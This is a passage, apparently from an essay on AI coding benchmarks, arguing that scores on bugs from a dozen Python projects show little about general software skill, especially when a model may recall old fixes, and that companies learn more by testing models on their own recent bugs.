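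This is a good reason to value narrow skills, but it supports a claim only about those tasks. A model that does well on new bugs in those 12 Python projects is useful to people who work on them, even if it does poorly elsewhere, but its score doesn't show that it is good at software engineering in general. If the model did well by recalling old fixes, the score is a poor guide even for Django users, because their next bug probably won't be one that somebody fixed years ago. A company with private code would learn more by testing the model on a sample of its own recent bugs.
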